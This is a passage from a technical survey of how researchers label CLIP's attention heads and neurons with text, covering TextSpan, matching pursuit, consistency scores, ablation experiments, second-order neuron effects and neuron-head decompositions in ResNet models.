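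All five top texts for L21H11, a geolocation head, name a country, city or region. Those for L22H2, a place head, describe a kind of setting that could be almost anywhere, such as a park, a home or a lake. Either kind of information could help CLIP tell a photograph of the sea from one of a forest, and Gandelsman and colleagues removed both kinds of head in their Waterbirds experiment.

The name given to a head's role can also be more specific than the texts it is based on. The texts for L23H10 include both numbers of people in a picture and numbers on their own, like "The number fifteen". We can't tell from the list whether the head carries information about how many things a photograph shows, the digits printed in it, or both.

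Several heads can share the same role. Besides L21H11, three other heads (L21H1, L22H13 and L23H6) have only geographical names in their top-five lists. L21H1 and L22H13 share three texts, for the Netherlands, the southeastern United States and the Australian bush. Because of this overlap, removing one location head would leave much of the location information in the image vector. At least five heads have lists made up mostly of colours. L22H11 has mainly greys and sepia, while L21H9 has blue, purple, pink and orange. Other heads have lists about animals (L22H6), clothing and other objects (L22H3), seasons (L22H7) and people (L23H4).

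### Finding images with a single head

A head with a clear role can be used to search for images that are alike in one respect. Ordinary CLIP similarity compares whole image vectors, which mix subject, setting, colour and everything else. Gandelsman and colleagues instead compare two images I and I′ by the inner product of one head's outputs,

⟨head(l, h)(I), head(l, h)(I′)⟩,

and retrieve the images for which it is highest. For the same photograph, different heads return different neighbours. In one example, a colour head returned pictures of black-and-white objects, while a counting head returned pictures that each showed two objects.

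This search uses no text, so its evidence about a head's role doesn't depend on the description pool. If a head labelled "colour" returns images with matching colours and unrelated subjects, the label is unlikely to be an accident of the sentences ChatGPT wrote. However, the evidence consists of example images, with no score for how often the neighbours match. The inner product also depends on the length of the head's output vectors, so an image with an unusually long vector can appear among the neighbours of many different images.

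### Heads without a clear role

Many of the 64 lists don't suggest any single property. The top five texts for L21H4 concern dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and ancient castle walls. The list for L20H10 has a bowl, a bottle and a laptop along with "Nostalgic pathways" and "Reflective ocean view". The list for L20H5 combines Samoa and the Colorado Rockies with the letter K and "Serendipitous discovery". Mixed lists like these are especially common in layer 20, the earliest of the four layers.

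Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Some heads may not correspond to any coherent property. The pool may lack descriptions of the property a head carries. Or several heads may have a coherent role only when their outputs are considered together.

A gap in the pool would be the easiest of these to fix, by adding sentences, but it is hard to know which ones to add when the list is mixed. Gandelsman and colleagues could ask ChatGPT for more colours and letters because they had already seen those patterns. TextSpan processes each head separately, so it can't reveal roles that heads have only in combination.

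The mixed lists also seem to be less stable. In a 2024 paper, Basile and colleagues ran TextSpan on the same model with the same pool and printed the results for four heads. For L22H8, they obtained the same five letters as Gandelsman and colleagues, in a slightly different order. For L21H11, both lists contained only places and shared three of the five. For L20H8, only "Vibrant urban energy" appeared on both lists. The other four texts were Rioja, Borneo, Icelandic glaciers and an oceanside scene in the original list, and the Galápagos Islands, Norway, "Evocative beauty" and "A skirt" in the new one. Four heads are too few for a general conclusion, but the individual texts mean little for a head like L20H8.

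These heads make it harder to remove a cue by its label. Both lists for L20H8 are largely about places, and Basile and colleagues call it a "scenery" head, but its texts also cover other things. The list for L22H12 includes the Namib Desert and the Brazilian rainforest alongside an ocean sunset, a countryside sunrise and a city at night, which could indicate landscape, lighting or both. Whoever selects the heads has to decide whether these count as location heads, since keeping them may preserve some information about the background and removing them may also discard unrelated information.

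## Checking whether a label is right

Calling a head a "location" head claims that the texts TextSpan chose account for much of the variation in the head's output, that they share one theme, and that the head affects CLIP's answers in the way the theme suggests. One of these claims can be true without the others. In the ImageNet test with 60 texts per head, the texts kept most of the model's accuracy even though some were garbled and many lists had no theme. Similarly, a list of five places doesn't show that CLIP uses the head to recognise places.

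### How much of the variation the texts cover

People usually label a head by reading its top five texts, which leave much of its output unexplained. In the *ResiDual* paper, Basile and colleagues measured the dimensionality of head outputs on 80,000 ImageNet images. In the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L, an average head needed 60 to 62 principal components to explain 99% of its variance, close to the maximum of 64. The first component explains only about 10% of the variance, and each later one explains no more than that. Five texts can't explain more than the first five components do, so they explain at most about half of an average head's variance, and probably much less.

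Basile and colleagues still describe the heads as low-dimensional, because they also used an estimator that allows for curved shapes. A coiled wire, for example, takes up three dimensions, but one number gives a position along it. The estimator uses each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and it found only 19 to 26 dimensions for heads in the last four layers. The two counts were much closer in the first layer (33 and 20), so the outputs of late heads seem to lie on strongly curved surfaces. Each text is a straight direction, which may describe one part of such a surface well and another part badly.

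The pool also limits the labels, because TextSpan always returns the number of texts it is asked for, even if nothing in the pool fits. Suppose a head's output varied with how blue a picture is, and the pool had no sentences about colour. TextSpan might return "Tranquil boating on a lake" and "Ocean sunset silhouette", and a reader would mistake the head for a location head. Researchers looking for gender therefore add demographic words to the pool.

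Labels also depend on the images. Basile and colleagues compared each head's principal components on ImageNet with its components on twelve other image collections and on random pixels. The similarity tended to fall towards the last layers, which are the ones that researchers label. A list of texts chosen on ImageNet may therefore describe a head less well on photographs of birds. (Methods that read labels from a head's weights avoid this problem, because they use no images.)

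### Matching pursuit

Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, the older algorithm that TextSpan closely resembles, can also choose the texts. It works as follows:

1. For each text, compute the inner product with every output and add up the absolute values.
2. Add the text with the largest sum to the list.
3. Find the weighted sums of all the texts on the list that come closest to the outputs, and subtract them.
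4. Repeat with what is left of the outputs.

TextSpan scores texts by variance, so it can choose a different text from matching pursuit, which sums the absolute values of the inner products. Suppose one text has inner products of 2, −2, 2 and −2 with four outputs, and another has 0, 0, 3.5 and −3.5. The sums of absolute values are 8 and 7, so matching pursuit picks the first text. The variances are 4 and 6.1, so TextSpan picks the second. Variance gives more weight to texts that separate a few images strongly. Unless the average output is subtracted first, matching pursuit can also pick a text because it matches something the head adds to every image. TextSpan ignores this constant part because it doesn't change the variance.

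A label that stays the same under both algorithms doesn't depend on the scoring rule. This is only a modest check, because both algorithms use the same pool and images and look for straight directions.

When Basile and colleagues compared TextSpan's lists with lists for the first principal component alone, they tested something narrower. Their agreement score for a head is

Z = |s − μ| / σ.

Here, s is the cosine similarity between the two selections, μ is the average similarity between TextSpan's selection and the whole pool, and σ is the standard deviation. L22H8, the letters head, scored highest of the 64 heads, at 4.93, and L20H8 scored lowest, at 0.02. Fourteen heads scored above 2, and 29 scored below 1.

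A label can be right even if its score is low. Head L22H11 scored only 0.58, although its texts are nearly all about greys, white and sepia. Several components may share its role.

A high score also doesn't mean that the label covers everything the head does. Basile and colleagues repeated the comparison with the second principal component. For L22H8, the texts were the letters G and J, Monument Valley, a fantasy world and a labyrinth, so the letters label fits mostly the first component. For L21H11, a geolocation head that scored 2.73 on the first component, the texts were Hungary, Californian vineyards, a woodland refuge, the Australian rainforest and the Canadian Rockies, so the location label fits both components.

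### Whether the texts share a theme

Someone who names a head after reading its texts will tend to find a name that fits them. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard tried to measure this fit with a Concept Consistency Score (CCS). They ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six CLIP models and kept five texts per head. ChatGPT, given five hand-labelled heads as examples, then named the theme of each list. Three other language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) judged whether each text fitted the name. The score is the number of texts, from 0 to 5, that all three accepted.

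A score of 5 is high, 3 is moderate, and 0 or 1 is low. Heads that score 2 or 4 belong to no class. In the OpenCLIP ViT-L-14, the 64 heads divide as follows:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Low | Low | None | Moderate | None | High |
| Heads | 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 19 | 21 |

To check the language models, one author judged 100 texts by hand. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.81 and 0.83 for the author and the models. This supports the models' judgements of whether a text fits a name, but doesn't test whether the name is informative.

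Some of the names are very broad. The list that Gandelsman and colleagues give for L23H9 includes texts about a cathedral, a reptile, a seagull, a clover and space exploration. ChatGPT named this head "Descriptive", and it scored 5 out of 5 because almost any text about an image is descriptive. Three more of the 21 high-scoring heads are named "Descriptive", "Descriptions" and "Visual". L22H11, whose texts mention greys and sepia, is in none of the three classes, so it must have scored 2 or 4.

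Location heads received mixed scores. The four heads whose top texts are all geographical names (L21H1, L21H11, L22H13 and L23H6) scored 5 under the name "Locations". L23H3 scored only 3 under the name "Settings", although all five of its texts in the list of Gandelsman and colleagues describe settings: a city square, a park, an indoor scene, an airport terminal and a hilltop hut. The two TextSpan runs may have returned slightly different texts, as they did for L21H6, where four of the five match. Still, keeping only heads that scored 5 would exclude L23H3, which may well separate water scenes from land scenes.

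The choice of judge also matters a great deal. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* used an "association score", the share of heads with at least three texts that match the head's name, and people judged the matches. Adding up the heads with a CCS of 3 or more gives the comparable figure:

| Model and training data | At least three matches, judged by people | At least three matches, judged by language models |
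|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 44% | 75% |
| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 15% | 63% |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 35% | 79% |
| ViT-B-16, LAION-2B | 17% | 77% |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 45% | 66% |
| ViT-L-14, LAION-2B | 56% | 84% |

The language models' figure is higher for every CLIP model, even though all three language models had to agree. Different names may explain part of the gap, since a broader name matches more texts. Both methods rank the ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-2B first, but they disagree on much of the remaining order. The share of CLIP's heads with a clear theme is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the names and the judging procedure.

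Fixing the categories before looking at any single head is one way to avoid overly broad names. *DeAR* (2026), which adapts CLIP to new tasks, automatically sorts the texts that TextSpan returns for the late heads of a ViT-B-16 into twelve groups, including location, text, animal and emotion. A head's score for a category is the share of its texts in that group, and heads with intermediate scores count as "mixed". A name invented to fit one head's list can't give that head a high score, although the categories still depend on the pool of candidate texts.

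### Whether removing the heads matters

Madasu and colleagues also tested what the heads do by setting their attention weights to zero and measuring zero-shot accuracy. Unlike mean ablation of a head's direct contribution, this removes the head's average output, and presumably also stops later layers from receiving its output.

The table shows results for two of the six models. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. In Country-211, the model has to identify which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in.

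| Task | ViT-L-14, LAION-2B: intact | 21 high heads removed | 3 low heads removed | ViT-B-16, OpenAI: intact | 10 high heads removed | 4 low heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 88.29% | 86.48% | 88.19% | 78.10% | 63.93% | 76.44% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 91.02% | 86.45% | 90.35% | 88.73% | 76.35% | 87.36% |
| ImageNet-A | 53.80% | 42.44% | 52.93% | 49.85% | 25.49% | 47.27% |
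| Country-211 | 26.41% | 16.38% | 25.66% | 22.81% | 10.72% | 21.79% |
| Oxford-Pets (breeds) | 54.10% | 56.12% | 57.16% | 52.72% | 49.12% | 51.89% |

Removing the high-scoring heads usually lowers accuracy more than removing the low-scoring ones, but there are more of them. On Food-101, the large model lost 4.57 points from removing 21 high-scoring heads and 0.67 points from removing three low-scoring ones, which is 0.22 points per head in both cases. One exception is the ViT-B-16 trained on LAION-2B, which lost 7.4 points on CIFAR-10 when Madasu and colleagues removed its six low-scoring heads and 3.9 when they removed its 13 high-scoring ones.

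A fairer comparison is to remove the same number of heads at random from those without a high score. Averaged over five random draws, this reduced accuracy less than removing the high-scoring heads did, though the difference was smaller in the larger models. High-scoring heads therefore seem to matter more for CLIP's accuracy, but this doesn't show that their labels are right, because a head can be important for reasons its label doesn't describe.

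Removing only the heads with a particular label tests the label more directly. When Madasu and colleagues removed the high-scoring location heads from ViT-B-16, accuracy on Country-211 fell from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. Their list for this model has one high-scoring head named "Locations" and two named "Settings", so between one and three heads account for most of the 12 points that the model lost without all ten high-scoring heads. This is good evidence that the location label describes something the model uses.

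The matching test for object heads is less convincing. In ViT-B-32, removing them lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.6% to 86.02%, compared with 87.02% for location heads and 87.22% for colour heads. These differences are small, and the 87.6% baseline differs from the 75.68% and 72.07% that the same paper reports elsewhere for its two ViT-B-32 models.

### High scores and social bias

Madasu and colleagues found that the high-scoring heads also contribute to social bias. For each of 104 occupations, they ranked photographs of people by their similarity to neutral prompts such as "A photo of biologist". They then computed MaxSkew, which increases as one group becomes more over-represented among the top results.

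On FairFace, a set of face photographs, removing the high-scoring heads lowered MaxSkew in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the OpenAI ViT-B-16, it fell from 64.61 to 55.55 for race and from 40.19 to 38.21 for gender. Only MaxSkew for race in the OpenAI ViT-L-14 rose, and only slightly. On a second dataset, SocialCounterfactuals, MaxSkew for gender fell from 4.05 to 1.22 in ViT-B-32 but rose from 0.81 to 2.03 in ViT-B-16.

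The paper concludes from this that the heads that help CLIP most are also "the primary contributors to social bias". The bias tables don't support so strong a claim, because they include no comparison with random or low-scoring heads. Lower accuracy could also explain part of the effect, since a damaged model ranks photographs less accurately, which moves its top results closer to a random sample, and a random sample has little skew. Ruling this out would require removing other heads that lower accuracy by the same amount and checking whether MaxSkew falls as much.

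### Head Pursuit

*Head Pursuit* uses matching pursuit in the opposite direction, to find the heads that match a given property. Basile and colleagues list words for the property, run the algorithm with only those words, and rank the heads by the share of each head's variance that the words explain. They then multiply the top heads' outputs by −1 and compare the effect with that of doing the same to random heads from the same layers.

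The main tests use generative vision-language models, which take an image and write text about it. The heads tested are in the part that produces language, so the results support the method rather than any label in CLIP's image encoder. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained after Basile and colleagues reversed 32 heads, with the median for random heads in brackets. They used the class names as the word list for each task.

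| Task | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Gemma3-12B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12% (99%) | 11% (92%) | 0% (100%) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 3% (88%) | 0% (41%) | 0% (38%) |
| DTD (textures) | 58% (96%) | 0% (87%) | 18% (53%) |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42% (74%) | 36% (61%) | 51% (70%) |

The selected heads matter far more than random ones for digits, but the difference is smaller for satellite images, where reversing even random heads does considerable harm. Reversing a head is also harsher than removing it, because the model then receives the opposite of the head's usual contribution.

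The heads selected for one task also affected related tasks. In LLaVA-NeXT, reversing the heads selected for handwritten digits or house numbers clearly lowered accuracy on traffic signs, many of which show numbers. This suggests that these heads are involved in processing numbers in general, not just those in one dataset.

Image captions give a more specific test, because they show whether a single property disappears while the rest of the caption stays intact. Reversing 16 colour heads in LLaVA-NeXT reduced the number of colour words to 18% of the original, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed at 91%. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Multiplying the outputs of 32 colour heads by five produced 2.4 times as many colour words.

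The word list can still lead the search to the wrong heads. Gemma3 splits some sentiment words into several tokens, so the algorithm, given a list of sentiment words, picked heads that specialise in writing individual letters. These heads did explain a high share of the variance, but for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Basile and colleagues had to restrict the list to words that are a single token.

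### Whole heads or parts of heads

*ResiDual* provides evidence about CLIP's heads that doesn't depend on reading lists of texts. Basile and colleagues kept only the 5% of heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L that best classified a task's images on their own, and set everything else to zero. Average accuracy over ten tasks was 73%, compared with 70% for the whole model and 33% for random heads. On MNIST it was 85%, compared with 54% for the whole model, so some heads evidently carry information that the rest of the model obscures.

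The ResiDual method learns a weight for each principal component of every head and MLP step, and leaves the network and the class texts unchanged. When trained on labelled images, it raised the average accuracy to 92%. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy rose from 41% to 86%, while a learned linear map of the final image vector reached 75%. The components of a single head can therefore differ in how useful they are for a task, and removing the whole head discards the useful ones along with the rest.

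*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) casts more doubt on treating heads as units. It measured how unevenly activity in a vision transformer was spread over the 12 heads of a layer, and did the same for random groupings of the same dimensions. Activity was only slightly more uneven across the real heads, and the difference was well within the variation across the dataset. The paper concludes that heads are "minimally specialized". However, this measure only shows whether few heads are active at a time. A colour head could be active for every photograph and still carry information only about colour, so the result doesn't contradict the location test on Country-211.

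### Checks to ask for

A second pool should come from someone who hasn't seen the first results. It also helps to hold back some texts about the supposed theme and test whether they fit the head as well as the chosen ones do. Basile and colleagues used a similar check for offensive language in Mistral-7B. They selected 32 heads with one list of toxic words, reversed those heads, and counted other toxic words in the model's answers. The count fell to 72% of its original value on one test set and 56% on another, while reversing random heads had no such effect.

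A second algorithm is most useful if it makes different assumptions from TextSpan. Searching for similar images with a single head, for example, uses no texts. Another option is to compare datasets. Basile and colleagues found that L23H10, the counting head, stood out on both handwritten digits and house numbers, which suggests that it responds to printed or written numbers and not only to the number of objects. L23H1 also stood out on both, but they considered it less specific because it stood out on random pixels too.

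The example images used to check a label should include ordinary ones as well as the best matches. Gandelsman and colleagues picked three heads at random and, for each of a head's top ten texts, retrieved the three ImageNet validation images that matched it best. In most cases the images fitted the text. But three images out of 50,000 are a favourable sample, and the best matches for "An isosceles triangle" could show triangles even if the head mostly responded to something else. A random sample, sorted by the head's output, would show whether the label also holds in the middle of the range and at the opposite end.

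Patch heatmaps can reveal what a set of images has in common. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), the top images for features in heads that respond to written text showed unrelated subjects, and only the heatmaps, which marked the lettering, made the connection clear. For features in other heads, the top images all showed the same object, either a mallard or a film camera, and the heatmaps marked that object.

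The most important check is to ablate the labeled heads and test the model on a task that needs the property and on one that doesn't, then repeat this with an equal number of random heads from the same layers. The first task has to match the label closely. Ablating heads on Country-211 tests whether they help identify a country, but the misleading cue in Waterbirds is whether the scene is water or land. A suitable test for heads that carry that cue would be telling oceans and lakes from forests in pictures without birds.

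## Labelling neurons

Researchers labelled CLIP's neurons before its attention heads. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNet models. They found neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words, and called them multimodal. One neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic drawings of him and images of the word "spider". In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic (responding to several unrelated concepts) and 6% uninterpretable. They chose the labels by hand after looking at hundreds of images and words for each neuron. Some concepts seem to have no neuron of their own. According to *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's blog post about this research, CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but the researchers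 never found a neuron for the city.

Labelling by hand is too slow for tens of thousands of neurons. Early automatic methods picked each label from a fixed list of concepts. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which composes a description instead. MILAN takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most and marks the regions where the neuron is active. It then searches for the description d with the highest value of

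log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d),

where E is the set of marked regions. The first term is high if people would describe these regions with d. The second lowers the score of phrases that people would use for almost any neuron. Two models trained on 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 neurons estimate the probabilities. MILAN still makes mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used CLIP itself to describe neurons in vision networks. Both methods start from the images that activate a neuron, so their labels describe when it is active and not what it contributes to the model's answer.

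### Why the method for heads fails

TextSpan labels a head by the variation in its direct contribution. The direct contributions of the MLP steps are nearly constant, so labels based on them would describe almost nothing that CLIP uses.

The direct contribution also leaves out most of what a neuron does. Only the class token's final state is projected into the joint space, so a neuron contributes directly only through its activation on the class token. If a neuron is strongly active on a patch showing a beak, that activation can affect the output only after a later attention head moves the information to the class token, and the direct contribution doesn't include this effect.

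A neuron's indirect effect includes the information that later attention heads move. But Gandelsman and colleagues point out that many neurons encode the same concept, so when researchers replace one neuron's activation with its average, the others compensate and the neuron can look unimportant. Other research has found this kind of self-repair in language models too.

### The second-order effect

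In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues took an approach between these two. They traced what a neuron contributes to the image vector through later attention heads, and called this contribution the neuron's second-order effect.

Take a neuron in layer l, and let p(i) be its activation on token i. Let u be the fixed vector that the MLP step adds to a token for each unit of activation. The neuron then adds p(i) u to token i. This term stays in the residual stream, so it is part of the token that every head in a later layer l′ receives. The contribution of token i through such a head was

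α(i, l′, h) P W(l′, h) z(i, l′ − 1).

Putting the neuron's term p(i) u in place of the whole token z(i, l′ − 1) gives the neuron's share. Adding up the shares over all tokens, heads and later layers gives the second-order effect for image I:

φ(I) = Σ_{l′ > l} Σₕ [ Σᵢ p(i) α(i, l′, h) ] P W(l′, h) u.

For each head, the expression in square brackets is a single number, the neuron's activation weighted by how much attention the head pays to each token. The rest, P W(l′, h) u, is a vector in the joint space that depends only on the network's weights. So each later head has a fixed direction for the neuron, and the image determines how far the neuron moves the image vector along that direction.

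For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on one patch of water and zero elsewhere. A head that gives this patch an attention weight of 0.2 multiplies its fixed direction by 0.6. A head that gives the patch a weight of 0.01 multiplies its own direction by 0.03, so it adds very little.

Layer normalization needs the same correction as in the split into heads.

The second-order effect leaves out any changes a neuron causes in the activations of neurons in later layers or in the attention weights α, which the formula treats as fixed. A neuron can, for instance, make a head attend more to a bird's feet. Gandelsman and colleagues name both omissions as limitations.

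### Late, selective and close to one direction

Gandelsman and colleagues studied these effects mainly in OpenAI's ViT-B-32, which has 12 layers. They replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images, then measured zero-shot accuracy on the validation images. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10. This fits the position of the heads with the largest direct effects, which are in layers 9 to 11.

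The researchers conclude that each neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images. Accuracy barely changed when they kept a neuron's effect only for the 100 images where it was largest and replaced it with its average for all the others. Accuracy dropped significantly when they replaced the effect with its average only for those 100 images.

A neuron's effect can in principle spread over many directions, because each later head has its own. In practice, the approximation

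φ(I) ≈ x(I) r + b

works well. Here r is a single direction for the neuron, x(I) is a number that depends on the image, and b is the neuron's average effect. The direction r is the first principal component of the neuron's largest effects. Replacing every neuron's effect in a layer with this approximation lowered accuracy by a negligible amount.

A single direction, and therefore a single list of words, summarizes a neuron's second-order effects much better than its indirect effects. In layer 9, the first principal component explained 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects but only 11.0% in the indirect effects. Averaging out the second-order effects in that layer left an accuracy of 29.6%, while averaging out the indirect effects left 52.3%.

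Still, more than half the variance (51.8%) lies in other directions. The accuracy test suggests that this variance does little to help CLIP tell ImageNet classes apart, perhaps because the deviations of thousands of neurons partly cancel out. It could matter more in a task that depends on backgrounds.

The same patterns appeared on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and in a ViT-L-14 trained on LAION data. Computing the ablations for the larger model took five days on one A100 GPU.

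### From a direction to words

Since r lies in the joint space, it can be written approximately as a weighted sum of text vectors:

r ≈ γ₁ t₁ + γ₂ t₂ + … + γₘ tₘ.

Gandelsman and colleagues choose the texts with orthogonal matching pursuit, the version of matching pursuit for a single vector. A negative weight γ means that the direction points away from that text. Their pools of candidate texts were the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common, and about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes. They then replaced each neuron's direction with its weighted sum of texts and measured accuracy on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images.

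With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy came close to that of the original model. Full descriptions did better than single words when each neuron had few texts, but the advantage disappeared as the number grew. High accuracy with 128 texts is weak evidence that the words fit, because the joint space of ViT-B-32 has only 512 dimensions, and 128 vectors chosen from 30,000 can probably approximate almost any direction in it, even a meaningless one. In their work on heads, Gandelsman and colleagues tried a pool of random vectors. Repeating that test on neurons would show how much of the accuracy depends on the words.

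These are the four texts listed for some neurons in layer 9. A minus sign marks a negative weight.

| Neuron | From the pool of 30,000 words | Some texts from the pool of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent | "Picture with falling snowflakes", "Photograph taken during a holiday service" |
| 391 | woodworking, −swelling, cedar, heirloom | "Image with a traditional wooden sled", "Picture showcasing beach accessories" |
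| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan | "Photo with a lime garnish", −"Picture featuring lifeboat equipment" |
| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | "Photo that features a stretch limousine", "Image capturing a suit with pinstripes" |
| 974 | runners, races, −dolphin, expiration | −"Photograph taken during a race", −"Silhouette of a running dog" |

Neuron 4 looks coherent, since "closings" and "advent" both go with winter. Neuron 2914 is polysemantic. Its words include "yacht" and "cabriolet" (a kind of convertible car), and the images it affects most show both boats and cars. Its descriptions also include a pinstriped suit and a bullmastiff's neck folds. When Gandelsman and colleagues looked at the top 50 images for such neurons instead of the top ten, they saw further concepts that the four texts didn't cover.

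A weight's sign is meaningful only relative to the other signs in its list. A principal component has no preferred sign, since r and −r describe the same axis. For neuron 974, "races" has a positive weight in one list and the description of a race has a negative weight in the other, probably because the two lists use opposite ends of the axis.

Gandelsman and colleagues also described whole images by combining the texts of the neurons active on them. In their examples, 29 to 59 neurons in layer 9 were active per image, and the top words fitted the objects and their surroundings. They counted a neuron as active only on the 2% of images where its effect was largest, so an average of about 61 of the layer's 3,072 neurons must be active per image. The small counts in the examples therefore aren't separate evidence of selectivity. A more informative result is that the top word for each image came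 from only one or two neurons, although other active neurons could have shared it.

Polysemantic neurons may matter less than others in some networks. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports an experiment on ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier in which one neuron responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. The researchers removed neurons starting with those whose descriptions contained the most dissimilar words, and accuracy fell substantially less than when they removed random neurons. Nobody seems to have repeated this with second-order labels in CLIP, where polysemantic neurons such as 2914 may matter more.

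### Fooling CLIP with overlapping concepts

If one neuron serves two concepts, a picture of one could add to CLIP's score for the other. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to test their labels. To make pictures of dogs that CLIP would classify as deer, they proceeded as follows:

1. In layers 8 to 10, they selected the 100 neurons whose directions r affect the choice between "dog" and "deer" most.
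2. They scored each word by adding up, over these neurons, its weight γ times the inner product of r with the difference between the two class vectors. The 25 words with the highest scores were the candidate cues.
3. They asked the language model LLaMA3 for image descriptions that mentioned a dog and as many of these words as possible, but no deer.
4. They gave ten of the descriptions to an image generator, DeepFloyd IF, which made ten images from each.
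5. By hand, they removed images that contained a deer or lacked a dog.

For comparison, they repeated the process with 100 random neurons, with labels based on indirect effects, and with the words whose text vectors were most similar to the difference between the classes. The table shows how many of 100 images fooled the classifier, averaged over three runs.

| Object shown → class chosen | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
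|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Second-order labels did best in every task, averaging 9.7 images, compared with 0.6 for random neurons. The task with dogs and deer is an outlier, and the average without it is 6.5. For birds and frogs, the standard deviations (4.5 for second-order effects and 2.9 for similar words) are too large to tell from three runs which of the two methods is better.

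This is better evidence for the labels than the accuracy of the rebuilt vectors, because a word that didn't fit the neurons wouldn't be expected to cause a misclassification. The comparison with random neurons also shows that cluttered or odd pictures alone rarely cause one. However, the test doesn't show why a word favours the wrong class. The two concepts may share a neuron by accident, or because they often appear in the same photographs, as water and waterbirds do.

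Gandelsman and colleagues also used the neurons to outline objects. They picked the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions had the largest absolute inner products with the class name. They averaged these neurons' activations at each patch, rescaled the result to between 0 and 1, and marked every patch above 0.5 as part of the object. On ImageNet-Segmentation, this method labelled more pixels correctly than the patch split (78.1% against 76.5%) and had a slightly higher mIoU (59.0% against 58.1%). Its heatmaps also cover more of each object.

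### Neuron-head pairs in ResNet models

In CLIP's ResNet models, a nonlinear function follows each addition, which rules out a split by layers. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* therefore splits only the output of the final attention layer, with one term for each combination of a neuron in the last convolutional layer and an attention head:

c(n, h) = [ Σᵢ α(i, h) p(i, n) ] w(n, h).

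Here p(i, n) is the activation of neuron n at position i, α(i, h) is the attention weight of head h at that position, and w(n, h) is the row of head h's matrix for neuron n. The attention layer in RN50x16, the paper's main model, has 48 heads, so each neuron is in 48 neuron-head pairs.

To test how many directions each unit needs, the researchers replaced its contributions with their projections onto principal components. ImageNet accuracy for RN50x16 was as follows:

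| Replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 70.7% |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% |
| Four directions per neuron | 70.0% |

The perfect score for pairs follows from the formula, though the paper presents it as an empirical finding. The bracket is a number and w(n, h) is a fixed vector, so a pair can vary along only one direction. The result for whole neurons is more informative. A neuron in this model adds up 48 different directions, and replacing the sum with even the best of them loses almost four points, whereas one direction per neuron was enough in the vision transformer.

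Accuracy also depends mostly on a small share of the pairs. Keeping the most important 20% and averaging out the rest lowered it by only about 5%. Keeping only the top 10% of pairs gave accuracy nearly 38 points higher than keeping the top 10% of whole neurons.

Some pairs have a narrower role than their neuron. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, and its top words are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". The images with the largest contributions from its pair with head 21 show butterfly patterns on clothing. The pair's words are "butterfly", "grizzlies" and, with a negative weight, "roses", none of which refers to clothing. The researchers found "butterfly clothing" by looking at images, and for other neurons they asked ChatGPT to compare the top images of pairs and neurons. In these cases, a text label alone would have missed what set the pair apart.

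Pairs are still polysemantic. Even among the top ten images for the butterfly pair, one doesn't fit. The paper measures this by the spread of the image vectors of each neuron's or pair's top ten images, where a small spread suggests a single concept. Far more pairs than neurons had a small spread, but there are 48 times as many pairs, so the raw count is weak evidence on whether a typical pair is less polysemantic than a typical neuron.

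The pairs were useful in two applications. On PASCAL Context, where every photograph contains several kinds of object, multiplying the heatmaps of neurons and heads gave an mIoU of 26.2%, compared with 24.7% for head maps alone and 16.5% for neuron maps alone. The best earlier method for a CLIP ResNet in the comparison reached 22.8%, while a leading method for vision transformers reached 40.1%. In a collection of car photographs from different years, the contributions of pairs matching "yellow" and "convertible" correlated with the shares of yellow cars and convertibles, at 0.85 and 0.71 respectively.

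### Has removing labelled neurons helped the worst group?

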